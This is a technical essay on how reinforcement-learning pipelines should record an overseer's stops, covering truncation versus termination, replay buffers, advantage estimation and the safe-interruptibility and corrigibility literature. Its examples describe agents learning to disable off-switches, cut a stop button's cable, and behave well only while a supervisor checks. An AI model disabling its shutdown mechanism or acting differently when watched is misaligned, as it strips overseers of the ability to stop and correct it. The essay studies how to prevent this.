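These experiments show that a neural-network critic can often estimate the value of continuing after a cut well enough for truncation to work. They show less about whether agents learn to avoid stops. A time limit arrives after the same number of steps whatever the agent does, so the agent can't learn to prevent it, but a supervisor's stops often depend on where the agent is and what it is doing. Those stops may also cluster in states from which the agent rarely gets to continue, where the critic has the least data.

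Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from many different states to keep the critic's estimates reliable. Too many stops can make those estimates less reliable even when the code records the stops correctly. Pronovost and colleagues added random, unjustified stops to Lunar Lander, recorded them as truncations and kept the penalty of −1. Success fell from 99% without them to 91% when they interrupted nine in ten episodes of normal length, and to 61% when they interrupted 99 in 100. The researchers attribute the decline to a lack of data, because the agent rarely saw the later part of a landing.

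### What these experiments left out

None of these experiments involved a human overseer. The stops came from a comparison with an expert policy, a line on a track, a tile or a timer. Pronovost and colleagues argue that simulation suits their purpose better because it is hard to control when people intervene. They did imitate one human weakness by delaying stops by up to 64 steps. But human supervisors also change their standards over time and react to things the agent can't observe. Such stops can distort the critic's estimates even when they are recorded as truncations, as in the example of the worthless boxes.

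None of the experiments tested both ways of recording stops in an environment with a button that disables them. In the lander and cart-pole tests, the agent could avoid stops only by behaving differently, so these tests don't show whether it would tamper with the stopping mechanism if it could. At Joel Lehman's suggestion, Möhn lists among his ideas for further research a test in which the agent could "cut the cord" to the interruption button.

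The off-switch gridworld could be adapted for this by ending the episode at the tile instead of freezing the agent. With the route lengths from the illustration above, and ignoring discounting, the two plans would have these values:

| What happens at the tile | Direct route | Route via the button |
|---|---|---|
| The agent freezes until step 100 | −30 | **36** |
| The episode ends, recorded as terminal | 17.5 | **36** |
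| The episode ends, recorded as truncation | **40** | 36 |

With terminal recording, a stop at the tile leaves the agent with −5, so the direct route averages 17.5 and pressing the button is still the better plan. With truncation, the critic adds the 45 points the agent could still have earned from the tile, so pressing the button loses the agent 4 points.

An imperfect critic could reverse that advantage. If it undervalued the tile by more than 8 points, the agent would again do better to press the button. A useful experiment would therefore train on-policy and off-policy agents with each kind of recording, count how often they press the button, and compare the critic's estimate for the tile with what agents earn when nobody stops them.

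## How should a training pipeline store and use a stop?

An experiment like that depends on training code that records stops correctly, which takes more than setting the flag. The learning target also uses the observation at the stop, the action and sometimes a sequence of rewards. A mistake in any of these can bring back the incentive that truncation removes, usually without an error message.

Pronovost and colleagues based their experiments on Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library of deep reinforcement learning algorithms. It includes replay-based methods such as DQN, and on-policy methods such as PPO and A2C, which collect a batch of new steps, learn from it and discard it. The library can handle truncation in both kinds of method, but only if the environment reports the stop correctly.

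### Reporting the stop

A convenient place for the stop button is a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that can change what passes between it and the agent:

```python
class StopButton(gymnasium.Wrapper):
    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        if button_pressed():
            truncated = True
            info["stopped_by_overseer"] = True
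        return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

The wrapper doesn't change `terminated`. If the robot finishes its task on the same step that someone presses the button, `terminated` and `truncated` are both true. The ending then counts as a termination because the robot can't receive any more reward. The wrapper records the reason for the stop in `info`, a dictionary that the agent doesn't observe. The critic can therefore evaluate the last state like any other, without a "stopped" signal that appears nowhere else in its data.

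Stable-Baselines3 converts the two flags back into the older `done` signal. According to its *Vectorized Environments*, the library's environments add a note called `TimeLimit.truncated`, which is true if the environment reported a truncation and no termination. When the note is true, the algorithm should bootstrap. Despite its name, the note covers a supervisor's stop as well as a time limit.

The Farama Foundation explains that Google's TensorFlow Agents library avoids the ambiguity of `done` by having environments return a discount at each step instead. A real ending sets the discount to zero, while a stop can leave it unchanged. The Foundation decided against this design for Gymnasium, partly because it wanted environments to be independent of the method used to solve them.

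### What the replay buffer needs

A stop can be stored the same way for DQN, SAC and TD3 (a method for continuous actions such as motor torques), because all three use the one-step target r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′). They differ in how they calculate V(s′). DQN takes the highest action value in s′, as Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn* shows. TD3 and SAC use the lower of two critics' estimates for an action from their policy, and SAC adds its bonus for varied actions.

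For these targets, a transition needs only the `terminated` flag. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) gives example code for Gymnasium that stores only this flag, so a truncated transition looks like any other in the buffer. It is still worth storing `truncated` and the reason for the stop, because computing targets over several steps requires knowing where the recording stopped, and someone may later want to change how the stops count.

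Training code often runs many copies of an environment in parallel and resets each copy automatically when its episode ends. In Stable-Baselines3, the observation returned with `done` is therefore the first one of the next episode, and the true last observation is stored separately under `terminal_observation`. The code in *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm* replaces the new episode's observation with the true last one before storing the transition.

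If the wrong observation stays in place, the target for a stopped step depends on the value of the starting state. For a robot that starts in room A, this has the same effect as recording that a person carried it there, which can make the button the best plan again.

This mistake does no harm when stops are recorded as terminations, because the code multiplies the value of the next state by zero. It can therefore go unnoticed for years and cause problems only when someone switches to truncation.

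A custom parallel environment for Stable-Baselines3 has to supply `terminal_observation`, but neither the replay-based code nor the on-policy code checks for it. If it is missing, the replay-based code stores the reset observation and bootstraps from it. The on-policy code skips bootstrapping, which has the same effect as recording the stop as a termination.

Gymnasium has three ways of resetting parallel environments, and Towers warns that training code has to be written for a specific one:

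| Reset mode | Where the true last observation is | What the code must do |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step (the default) | In the ordinary observation | Skip the following step, which only resets the environment |
| Same-step | In `info["final_obs"]` | Use it in place of the ordinary observation |
| Disabled | In the ordinary observation | Reset the finished environments itself |

In next-step mode, failing to skip the reset step adds a false transition to the buffer. Suppose the supervisor stops the warehouse robot in room B, and the next episode starts in room A. The buffer then contains a step in which the robot worked in B, earned nothing and arrived in A. If half of the real working steps in B ended in a stop, a third of the stored working steps there would be false. The estimated value of B would settle at 6.17 instead of 10. Going to B would then appear to be worth 5.55, less than the 6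 for staying in A, so the robot would stay in A even though every stop had the correct flag.

Programs often rescale observations before the critic uses them, so the last observation must also have the same scale as the others. In Gymnasium 1.1, several wrappers that do this don't support same-step mode, because they would leave the observation in `info` unscaled. Stable-Baselines3 stores unscaled observations in its replay buffer and undoes the scaling of the last one to match.

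**Targets over several steps.** When a stop cuts short an n-step target, which normally adds up n rewards, the discount on the critic's estimate has to match the number of steps actually taken. Suppose n is three and the stop comes after the second working step in room B. The correct target is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10

Code that always discounts by γ³ would get 9.19. Stable-Baselines3 avoids this by storing a separate discount with each n-step sample.

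The sum can also run past the end of the data. A full replay buffer overwrites its oldest entries, so the entry after the newest step belongs to a much older episode. *FastTD3*, a faster version of TD3, addressed this in the change *Fix replay buffer issues when n_steps > 1*, which marks the newest step as truncated during sampling unless it already ends an episode. This is a clear case of truncation because the recorded data stops there.

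**Old data.** A buffer that mixes the two kinds of recording teaches the critic an average of both. Suppose half of the stored working steps in room B come from a time when stops counted as terminal. With a stop after every other step, a quarter of all targets lose their future value, and the estimate for B settles at

1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 3.08

Pressing the button remains the best plan until the old records make up less than about one in forty of the stored working steps.

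Such a mixture can arise from a software update. Replay buffers saved before version 2.1.0 of Stable-Baselines3 don't distinguish time limits from other endings. When Stable-Baselines3 loads one of these buffers, it keeps the old behaviour and treats every ending as terminal.

Clearing the `terminated` flag corrects an old record only if the ending is known to have been a stop and the stored next observation is the true one. Nobody had a reason to check that observation while stops were recorded as terminations. If either piece of information is missing, starting with an empty buffer is safer.

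### When the overseer takes over

During an override, the replay buffer for DQN, TD3 and SAC should store the action the robot actually carried out. This change kept Rainbow from learning to disable the freezing tile in the off-switch gridworld.

Stable-Baselines3 stores the action that the agent chose, even if a wrapper executes a different one. If the wrapper replaces "drive forward" with "stand still", the buffer records that driving forward leaves the robot where it was. The wrapper can report the executed action in `info`, which Stable-Baselines3 passes to the buffer, and a custom buffer can store that action instead. The library rescales continuous actions to between −1 and 1 before storing them, so the executed action needs the same rescaling. Using a custom buffer also disables the library's usual setting for n-step targets, though the library gives a warning.

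The agent's rejected action has no outcome to record. If the overseer always blocks that action in some state, the critic has no data on its result there and must extrapolate from other data. Whether to penalise the action is a separate decision that depends on what the agent should learn from the stop.

Off-policy methods can also learn from the overseer's steps. Pronovost and colleagues suggest adding these steps to the data as examples of steps without interventions. The critic then learns what happens when someone steers the robot well, possibly in states that the agent rarely reaches alone.

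Multi-step targets should nevertheless end at the takeover. Suppose the robot works one step in room B and the overseer then holds it still for two steps, during which it earns no reward. A three-step target would be 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.29, so the override lowers the target for the robot's own action. Ending the sum at the takeover gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

On-policy methods shouldn't use the overseer's steps in this way. PPO compares how likely the current policy is to choose each stored action with how likely the policy was to choose it during data collection. This comparison assumes that the policy did choose the action. Storing the executed action with the policy's probability for it would still be wrong, because the overseer chose it.

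A simple solution is to record the takeover as a truncation. The wrapper returns `truncated = True` with the observation at that moment. When the training code calls `reset`, the wrapper lets the overseer finish and returns the first observation after the agent regains control. The robot doesn't have to return to a starting position. In the training data, one episode ends at the takeover and another begins when the agent regains control.

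### Advantage estimation at a stop

PPO and A2C adjust their policy using *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. They commonly calculate these with *generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE, which works backwards through the recorded steps. For step t, it first calculates the one-step surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − terminatedₜ)V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and then adds a share of the next step's advantage:

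Aₜ = δₜ + γλ(1 − doneₜ)Aₜ₊₁

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later surprises. The first equation uses `terminated`, and the second uses `done`. At a stop, the code therefore has to bootstrap first and then end the backward sum.

Suppose the warehouse robot works three steps in room B before the supervisor stops it. Each step earns 1, the critic values every state at 10, including the one where the robot is stopped, and γ and λ are both 0.9. If the stop is recorded as truncation, the TD error at each step is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. If it is recorded as termination, the last TD error is 1 − 10 = −9, and the advantage of each earlier step is 0.81 times that of the step after it. If the code mistakenly bootstraps from a reset state worth 4, the last TD error is 1 + 3.6 − 10 = −5.4.

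| Recording | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal | −5.90 | −7.29 | −9 |
| Truncation with the reset state | −3.54 | −4.37 | −5.4 |

PPO and A2C make actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Each step here went exactly as the critic expected, so the robot's policy should not change, and only recording the stop as truncation leaves it unchanged. The critic's targets are the advantages plus its current estimates. Recording the stop as termination lowers the three targets from 10 to 4.10, 2.71 and 1.

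Failing to end the backward sum at the stop causes a different error, because the robot gets credit for something that happened in another episode. If the first step of the next episode had an advantage of 5, the last step before the stop would gain 0.81 × 5 = 4.05.

When Pardo and colleagues adapted PPO to time limits, they changed GAE only by continuing to bootstrap from the last state. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* gets the same result by adding γV of the true last observation to the last reward when an episode is truncated, then treating the episode as done. In the example, the last reward becomes 1 + 9 = 10, the surprise is 10 − 10 = 0, and the backward sum ends there. The reward stored at a stop therefore includes this extra amount.

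The on-policy code also bootstraps whenever its batch is full, even in the middle of an episode. A full batch doesn't mean the robot will earn no more reward, and recording a stop as truncation applies the same reasoning to stops. Bootstrapping requires a critic, so methods that learn only from the total reward of whole episodes need a different solution.

Established libraries can still handle truncation incorrectly. In January 2026, MatthewCWeston (2026) reported that RLlib, another reinforcement learning library, ignored the critic's estimate for the last observation in truncated episodes when λ was zero. A run with λ = 0.9 wouldn't have revealed this error.

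A programmer can turn the three-step example into a test by replacing the critic with a function that returns 10, feeding in three rewards of 1 followed by a stop, and checking that all three advantages are zero. The function should return 4 instead for the reset observation, so that the test also catches the wrong-next-state error.

### Deleting stopped episodes

Deleting every episode that contains a stop may leave a set of episodes that is no longer representative. Deletion might still seem simpler, because the agent couldn't learn to avoid stops if its data never included any.

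An agent chooses between two actions, a and b. After b, the next step always earns 1/2. After a, the next step earns either 2/3 or nothing, with equal probability. The task then ends. The correct values are γ/2 for b and γ/3 for a, so the agent should choose b.

Now suppose an overseer stops the agent every time action a leads to the worthless outcome, and the code deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, a always earns 2/3, so its estimated value doubles to 2γ/3, which is more than the γ/2 for b. The agent therefore switches from b, which never leads to a stop, to a, which gets it stopped in half of its episodes.

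This can happen even if the overseer misses some bad outcomes. If the overseer stops the agent in a fraction p of them, the estimate for a is (2γ/3)/(2 − p), which exceeds γ/2 when p is above two thirds. Deleting only the last transition instead of the whole episode doesn't help, because that transition contains the worthless outcome. Keeping the transition restores the correct value of γ/3.

If the overseer stops episodes at random, deleting only the stopped transitions does not harm one-step targets, because those transitions are no better or worse than the rest. Deleting whole episodes would still be risky, because long episodes are more likely to contain a stop. When the overseer intervenes before a bad outcome, as with the worthless boxes, the log does not contain that outcome, and neither deletion nor truncation can recover it.

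A programmer can also delete data by accident. Stable-Baselines3 lets users attach a callback, a function that runs after every step and can halt training. If a programmer uses a callback as an emergency stop, the on-policy code quits without learning from the unfinished batch. The replay-based code keeps the earlier steps but quits before storing the latest one, the step that led to the stop.

Restarting training can add another error. If the replay buffer is in its memory-saving mode, the library by default marks the last stored step as `done` on restart. It issues a warning that the trajectory "will be truncated", but setting `done` records a termination. This hardly matters for an occasional restart, but a program that halted and restarted training at every stop would lose the stopped step and mark the step before it as terminal.

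### Continuing in simulation

A designer could let the agent keep earning reward in a simulation after a stop, instead of estimating what it would have earned. In *Enter the Matrix*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose a stop button that disconnects the agent from the robot. The agent then receives its inputs from a virtual copy of the world and sends its commands to a virtual robot, while a person can steer the real robot to safety. If the copy is good enough, the agent's data contain no sign of lost reward.

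Reconnecting the agent is the harder part. The person may have moved the robot, and if the agent were reconnected far from its work, having to get back would lower the value of the state it was in just before. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a copy of the agent. The copy steers the real robot back without learning, while the original keeps learning in the simulation. The original takes over again once the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

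The experiment used Q-learning in a small gridworld. The agent gained 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step everywhere else. A simulated person walked around and pressed a stop button up to 50 times in each 1,000-step trial. Each press moved the agent away from its cell. The agent could disable the button by reaching it first.

| Condition | Total reward recorded | Did the agent disable the button? |
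|---|---|---|
| No stops | 9,967 | No |
| Stops only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Ordinary stops during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

With the simulation and the gradual return, the agent recorded as much reward as if nobody had stopped it, although the real robot spent 263 steps away from its cell or on its way back. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the agent with immediate return disabled the button every time, while the agent with gradual return still did not disable it.

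Truncation is an easier way to avoid the problem of the robot's walk back. The recording ends at the stop, and a new one begins when the agent regains control. Since no transition connects the two, the reward lost by walking back lowers the value of the place where the person released the robot, but doesn't directly lower the value of the place where the person stopped it.

Truncation relies on the critic's estimate at the stop, which may be poor if the agent rarely gets any further. Simulation gives the agent experience of the states beyond the stop, but it has to match the real world closely. Riedl and Harrison point out that if the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to get itself stopped.

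Their evidence is also limited to a gridworld, which is trivial to simulate perfectly. They give no proof that the method always works, and it assumes the agent can't inspect or change the code that switches its inputs. For a real warehouse robot, building a good enough simulation could take more work than training the robot.

If training takes place in a simulator, the code can copy the simulator's state at the moment of the stop and let the agent continue in the copy. Doing this for a small sample of stops would show how much reward the agent would have earned without the stop, which is a direct check on the critic's estimates. The training data could still record every stop as a truncation.

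### A checklist

- Report the stop as `truncated`, leave `terminated` as the task sets it, and keep the reason out of the agent's observation.
- Save the true last observation before anyone moves the robot or resets the environment, and scale it like the others.
- Store `terminated`, `truncated` and the reason for the stop separately.
- End multi-step sums at every stop or takeover, and discount the critic's estimate by the number of steps actually taken.
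- In a replay buffer, store the action that the robot carried out. For PPO and A2C, leave out the overseer's steps.
- Correct or discard data from a time when stops counted as terminal.
- Keep stopped episodes, and don't use a callback that halts training as the stop button.
- Test the code with three rewards of 1 and a critic that returns 10 before the reset and 4 after it. With γ and λ at 0.9, all three advantages should be zero.

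## How does truncation compare with proven methods for interruptible agents?

Code that passes these checks computes the intended learning target, but this doesn't prove that an agent trained on it will ignore stops. Such proofs exist only for simpler algorithms, mostly ones that keep a separate table entry for each action in each state.

### Stops as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong model a stop as a temporary change in the agent's policy that leaves the environment as it is. An initiation function I gives the chance that a situation calls for a stop, and an interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions during it. A third quantity, θ, is the chance that the agent obeys the call. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

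θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s)

where π is the *base policy*, the agent's own.

A robot forced to stand still gets the same reward and ends up in the same place as one that chose to. Stops therefore don't change the rules that connect actions to outcomes, so an algorithm that learns only those rules can't learn anything about the stops.

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility by considering an agent that has trained under stops for some time and supposing that the stops then cease. They compare what its base policy would earn from then on with what the best possible policy would earn. The agent is safely interruptible if this gap shrinks to zero as training continues, for every choice of I and π_INT and some schedule on which θ rises to 1. In a weaker version, only the gap's average over time must shrink to zero. An agent that ignores stops but never learns its task would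 not meet the definition.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually collects under supervision can fail too. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but the overseer may force the agent to take b, which earns nothing.

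Without stops, always choosing a is best and is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the overseer intervenes at least half of the time in the second state, the same policy is worth less than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

This estimate is generous because it ignores every stop after the second step. Staying in the first state and always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the best plan under supervision is to stay there, where nobody intervenes. If the stops ceased, an agent that kept to this plan would get 0.2 less than the best available value, however long it had trained.

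### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap depends on which action it assumes will come next. The targets of the three algorithms that Orseau and Armstrong study differ only in that action:

| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′,a′) | The best one available |
| Sarsa | r + γQ(s′,a′) | The one the agent carries out, even if the overseer imposed it |
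| Safe Sarsa | r + γQ(s′,a′) | One drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer imposed another |

Suppose the supervisor makes the warehouse robot stand still, without reward, on half of its steps in room B. Q-learning learns that working there is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Its updates always use the higher value, so the forced steps don't distort what it learns. Sarsa averages over the actions the robot actually takes, including the forced ones. The average reward is 0.5 per step, so Sarsa values being in B at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and the robot prefers room A, which is worth 6. Safe Sarsa instead uses the action the robot would have taken without the interruption, which brings the value of B back to 10.

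Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. The positive results assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. They also assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often while its policy becomes increasingly greedy.

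That last requirement is why θ may reach 1 only in the limit, because an agent that always obeyed a stop in some state would never try its own actions there. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets θ to 1 − c/log t at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still disregard about 7% of stops after a million steps, which few operators would accept.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version of the property for a less simple learner, an idealised agent that can learn any computable deterministic environment, though no computer could run this agent.

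### The objective decides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it ignores stops. Leike and colleagues had suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore stops and on-policy ones adapt to them, but Safe Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns the value of its own current policy and still ignores stops.

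They study any setting in which something changes the agent's actions before they take effect. The *virtual policy* is what the agent chose, and the *empirical policy* is what it ended up doing. What the agent learns then depends on the objective that its algorithm pursues:

- **Bellman optimality**, the objective of Q-learning, assumes that the best action follows. Its solution is the best policy for a world without modifications.
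- **Virtual policy value** assumes that the agent's own choice follows, as in Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa. It has the same solution.
- **Empirical policy value** uses the action carried out, as ordinary Sarsa does. The agent takes future modifications into account but ignores any change to its current action.
- **Reward maximisation** compares whole policies by the reward they collect. Evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and keep what scores well, work this way. They adapt to every kind of modification.

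The third objective may have no solution. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* describes a supervisor who replaces one action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. As long as the agent sometimes does something else, this action looks best, so the agent moves towards always choosing it. Once the agent always chooses it, the replacement makes it look worse than an alternative.

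Langlois and Everitt tested the four objectives in a small world with a flawed reward. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the one it didn't choose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent gets a reward of −3.

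Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs of ten million steps. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task and exclude the effects of exploration.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is aborted | 0.6 |
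| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that worked honestly throughout would have averaged 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well whenever the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider the two lowest scorers arguably the most desirable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring modifications also has a drawback. In a second pair of tests, with 15 runs per algorithm, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. But in a world where drinking whisky makes the agent's later actions erratic, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it and the other two did not. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores self-inflicted damage if the designer models both in the same way. The designer can avoid this by logging the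 action the agent intended, instead of the one it carried out, when damage makes the two differ. The erratic actions then become part of how the world responds to the agent's choices, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

Virtual Sarsa wasn't entirely stable, even though the tests used tables of values. Towards the end of training, its average probability of disabling the switch rose, and individual runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this.

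### Where truncation fits

When the code truncates the recording at the takeover, the critic's value estimate for that state replaces the outcome of whatever the overseer did next. If the critic has learned from the agent's own steps, the resulting objective is the virtual policy value. With a Q-learning critic, the objective is Bellman optimality. Truncation thus moves an on-policy critic from the empirical objective to the virtual one without changing the algorithm.

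In the example with forced standing, the methods value a working step in room B as follows:

| Method | What counts after the takeover | Value of a working step in B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action | 10 |
| Safe Sarsa | The robot's own choice | 10 |
| Truncation at the takeover | The critic's estimate | 10 |
| Sarsa | The imposed action | 5.5 |
| Terminal recording at the takeover | Nothing | 1.82 |

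The drawback of truncation is that it discards the steps after the stop. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also learn from these forced steps, including the value of standing still. If the overseer steers the robot through an unfamiliar aisle, both algorithms learn from what happens there. An off-policy pipeline that uses truncation can keep those steps as separate data, but PPO can't.

Truncation covers stops that the proofs don't. Orseau and Armstrong assume that a stop leaves the environment's rules unchanged, and a mid-task reset breaks this assumption. If the code records the reset as terminal, even Q-learning learns a value of 1.82 for a working step in B, although it is proven safe under overrides. Truncation restores the original rules, because each stored transition has the reward and next state it would have had without the stop. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning then applies,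 provided the agent still tries every action in every state often enough.

The robot may not even have to disobey. If the supervisor ends the episode after every working step in B, each target is still 1 + 0.9V(B), so the estimate still settles at 10. The robot does need to act from the state in which the supervisor stopped it, but it can do so in another episode.

Truncation can't help an algorithm that has no learning target to correct. Evolution strategies see only that stopped episodes earn less.

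In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) train a simulated drone with PPO while supervisors occasionally take over the steering. They set the advantage to zero on every step that a supervisor controls, so the policy gets no credit or blame for actions it didn't take. But the critic still learns from the rewards on those steps, so it estimates the empirical policy value. In the warehouse, the same treatment would value being in room B at 5, and the robot would stay in A. Conrad and colleagues weren't trying to prevent this, because they were studying how the drone flies once it regains control.

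### Paying the agent for being stopped

There is another way to reach the truncation target. Suppose the code records a stop as terminal but adds a reward of γV(s′) to the last step. The target is then

(r + γV(s′)) + γ × 0 = r + γV(s′)

which is what truncation gives.

Such payments are older than the work on safe interruptibility. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against its makers. The AI has every reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong's remedy is to change its utility function, the measure of how good it considers each outcome. For outcomes in which some event X happens, the new utility is

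v = u − U(X happens) + U(X doesn't happen)

where u is the old utility and each U is the average old utility for that case, given the same history up to that point. The two cases then have equal value on average, so the AI gains nothing by changing the probability of X. For a stop recorded as terminal, the future is worth zero if the stop happens and γV(s′) if it doesn't. The correction is therefore γV(s′).

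Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, connect the same idea to learning algorithms. Their corrective reward is the value the agent expected under its old policy minus the value it expects under the new one. For Q-learning the correction is zero, because its target doesn't depend on what the agent does next. For Sarsa it is

αγ[Q(s′,a) − Q(s′,a′)]

where α is the learning rate, a is the agent's own choice and a′ the imposed action. Adding this to Sarsa's update produces Safe Sarsa. If the stop ends the episode and the code counts nothing after it, the second term is zero, and what remains is the truncation rule. Safe Sarsa and truncation are thus the same correction applied to different kinds of stop.

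In practice, the two forms can produce different learning targets. A compensatory reward stored in a replay buffer keeps the value it had at the time of the stop. If the critic estimated room B's value as 0 at that time, the compensatory reward was 0, and the stored transition still acts like a terminal one. With truncation, the buffer stores the next state instead, and the critic re-estimates its value at every update.

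Exact indifference also leaves ties between actions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that if an agent is precisely indifferent to shutdown, its preferred action is often undefined. With truncation, the warehouse robot doesn't press the button that disables stops, but only because pressing it takes an extra step. If the button were on the robot's path and took no extra time to press, both plans would be worth 9, and a small error in the critic would determine whether the robot pressed it.

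### Who looks after the button?

The best-known objection to indifference is that it gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that maximises one utility function until someone presses the button and another afterwards, with an added utility term in Armstrong's style to balance the two. The paper proves that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press, which helps if the worry is sabotage. But it also proves that the agent won't give up any utility to make sure that a press still works. For example, if the agent writes software for heavy machinery and including a shutdown command takes slightly longer, it leaves the command out.

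A robot trained with truncation has the same limitation. Suppose taking the direct route to room B would cut the stop button's cable, while a detour takes one more step. The direct route is worth 9 and the detour 8.1, so the robot takes the direct route and cuts the cable. It gains nothing from disabling the button itself, but its learning target includes no penalty for doing so.

Soares and colleagues describe a second failure, which truncation mostly avoids. Their agent evaluates each plan as if the button will stay unpressed. Suppose the agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the coin shows heads in every case without a press, so the plan looks worth 10 instead of 5. Truncation uses the value of the state in which the stop occurred, rather than an average over unstopped runs. A critic that has learned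 what tails is worth would estimate that value at zero, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm. Deleting stopped episodes repeats the original error, because it leaves only the runs in which the coin showed heads.

The problem of the neglected button is harder to solve. Soares and colleagues mention that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids it, but the agent then acts as if it held false beliefs and may take bad gambles. *Human Control* (2023) proves that indifference can make an agent obey shutdown instructions in a weak sense. However, the proof assumes that the agent's earlier behaviour leaves the person watchful and the shutdown option intact, including for any agents it has built, which is close to assuming that the problem doesn't arise.

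A more practical reply is to have someone other than the agent look after the stop button. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. People can route the button's cable where the robot doesn't drive. The designer can also make care of the button part of the task, with a reward large enough to justify the detour. Soares and colleagues distrust penalties for tampering because a capable agent would look for ways around them, but they also say that simple, less powerful agents are straightforward to shut down with a button. For a warehouse robot, then, the objection is mainly an argument for good engineering around the agent. The objection is stronger for agents that write software or start other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls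 for systems that track every process an agent has started or delegated, so that a stop can reach them all.

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge a related limit with scheduled stops, which they suspect need a completely different solution. If the robot knew it would be switched off at two every morning, its owner would want it to put down its boxes beforehand. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever stop it would not do this.

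### Learning from another agent's stops

An agent can also learn from stops imposed on another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

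Proven methods for interruptible agents require that what an agent learns from a given state and action not depend on how often stops occur. Q-learning can meet this requirement if agents observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own, because another agent's override then looks like a change in the world. Signaling every stop to all agents and dropping the steps during which any of them was under override fixes this. Dropping these steps is safe here because, given the state and the actions, the outcome does not affect whether a stop occurs.

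Truncating only Adam's log would therefore not eliminate the tailgating. Bob's log also has to stop when Adam's does and resume when Adam hands back control.

### What survives in a neural network

Truncation keeps the stop out of each individual target whether the critic is a neural network or a table.

The convergence proofs don't carry over to deep reinforcement learning because they rely on separate table entries, each of which the agent updates infinitely often. A neural network shares its weights among all states, so an update for one state shifts the estimates for others. Stops change which states the agent visits, so they can influence what it learns through the shared weights even if every target is correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that stops push agents into. They suggest drawing more often on data from agents that nobody has interrupted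 for a long time, but leave this to future work.

There was no proof that PPO and A2C are safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made so. Truncation corrects the advantages these methods rely on, but the policy still trains mostly in the states the overseer lets it reach.

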